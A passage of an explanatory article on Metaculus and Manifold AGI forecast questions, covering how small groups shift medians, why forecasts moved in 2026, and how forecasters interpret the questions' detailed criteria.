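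A small group may also have caused some of the changes in the forecast. Metaculus gives recent predictions more weight, and a common rule of thumb is that about √n new predictions can substantially shift a forecast with n participants. With 1,700 forecasters, that is about 41. The seven-month jump in September 2025 could therefore reflect the views of a few dozen active users.

Astra's launch is the obvious explanation for the reversal in autumn 2026, though the timing is the only evidence. The forecast for the companion question on the "first general AI system" also moved earlier. On 4 September, a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog gave Metaculus' AGI median as February 2033, and by October it was 8 November 2030. That question doesn't include an Atari game, so forecasters were not just reacting to Astra's run in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

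In the October forecast, forecasters saw a one-in-four chance that the settlement date would be no later than 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Taken literally, this means somebody might already have publicly described a qualifying system, which is possible because the settlement date can be earlier than the ruling. Some of that probability may instead come from people who never updated an old forecast. But in the three earlier copies in the table that give a one-in-four date, that date was still about four or five months away.

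### Which question the forecasters are answering

People who quote the median forecast as an AGI date assume that forecasters have general intelligence in mind. Others dismiss the median as a forecast about a video game because they assume forecasters are applying the question's detailed criteria. There is some evidence for each assumption.

Some forecasters clearly do take the detailed criteria into account. One user of the Manifold market bet against "weak AGI" by the end of 2025 because of the Atari and "unified system" requirements. The Metaculus probabilities are also consistent with the wording, under which passing all four tests can't be more likely than passing the Turing test alone. In late 2024 forecasters gave the "silver" Turing test a 60% chance of being passed by 2026, while the copy from before July 2025 showed about a 25% chance of weakly general AI by late December 2025.

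Other forecasters substitute their own idea of AGI. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that in 2018 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance by 2040 on a different Metaculus question, about machines reaching parity with human intelligence. He took it to mean AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work, although the question's actual criteria might be met sooner. Press summaries can also change the criteria. The Decoder, for example, described the SAT requirement as solving the problems "without explicit training", which is much stricter than a limit of ten exams in the training data.

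Forecasts on a related Metaculus question suggest that this confusion is common. The median of its 357 forecasters was 28.1 months between "(weak) AGI" and the first superintelligent AI. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months *before* the median date for the first general AI system. Medians from different groups can't strictly be added, and the general AI question requires a robot that can assemble a model car, which a superintelligence might not have. Still, a 28-month gap makes more sense if some forecasters imagine weak AGI as close to a human mind rather than as a chatbot that has finished an Atari game.

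Even Metaculus's harder question, on strong AGI, may be too easy. The creator of the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worried that a "rigid model", unable to develop new abilities for itself, might meet the question's criteria. Traders gave a 76% chance that the system that settles the question will fall short of what the market's creator would call AGI. That figure is weak evidence because very little play money was at stake, but the objection applies even more strongly to the four tests for weakly general AI.

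A highly capable system could also fail to meet the criteria. In an online discussion of the two questions, one participant pointed out that both require somebody to build a system that passes the Turing test, so it isn't enough that a company could easily do so. He added that a system able to automate all knowledge work, but not to control a robot, would transform the economy and still fail the harder question. The weakly general AI question could remain open for years after such a system arrived because its developer had never trained it to pass for a person.
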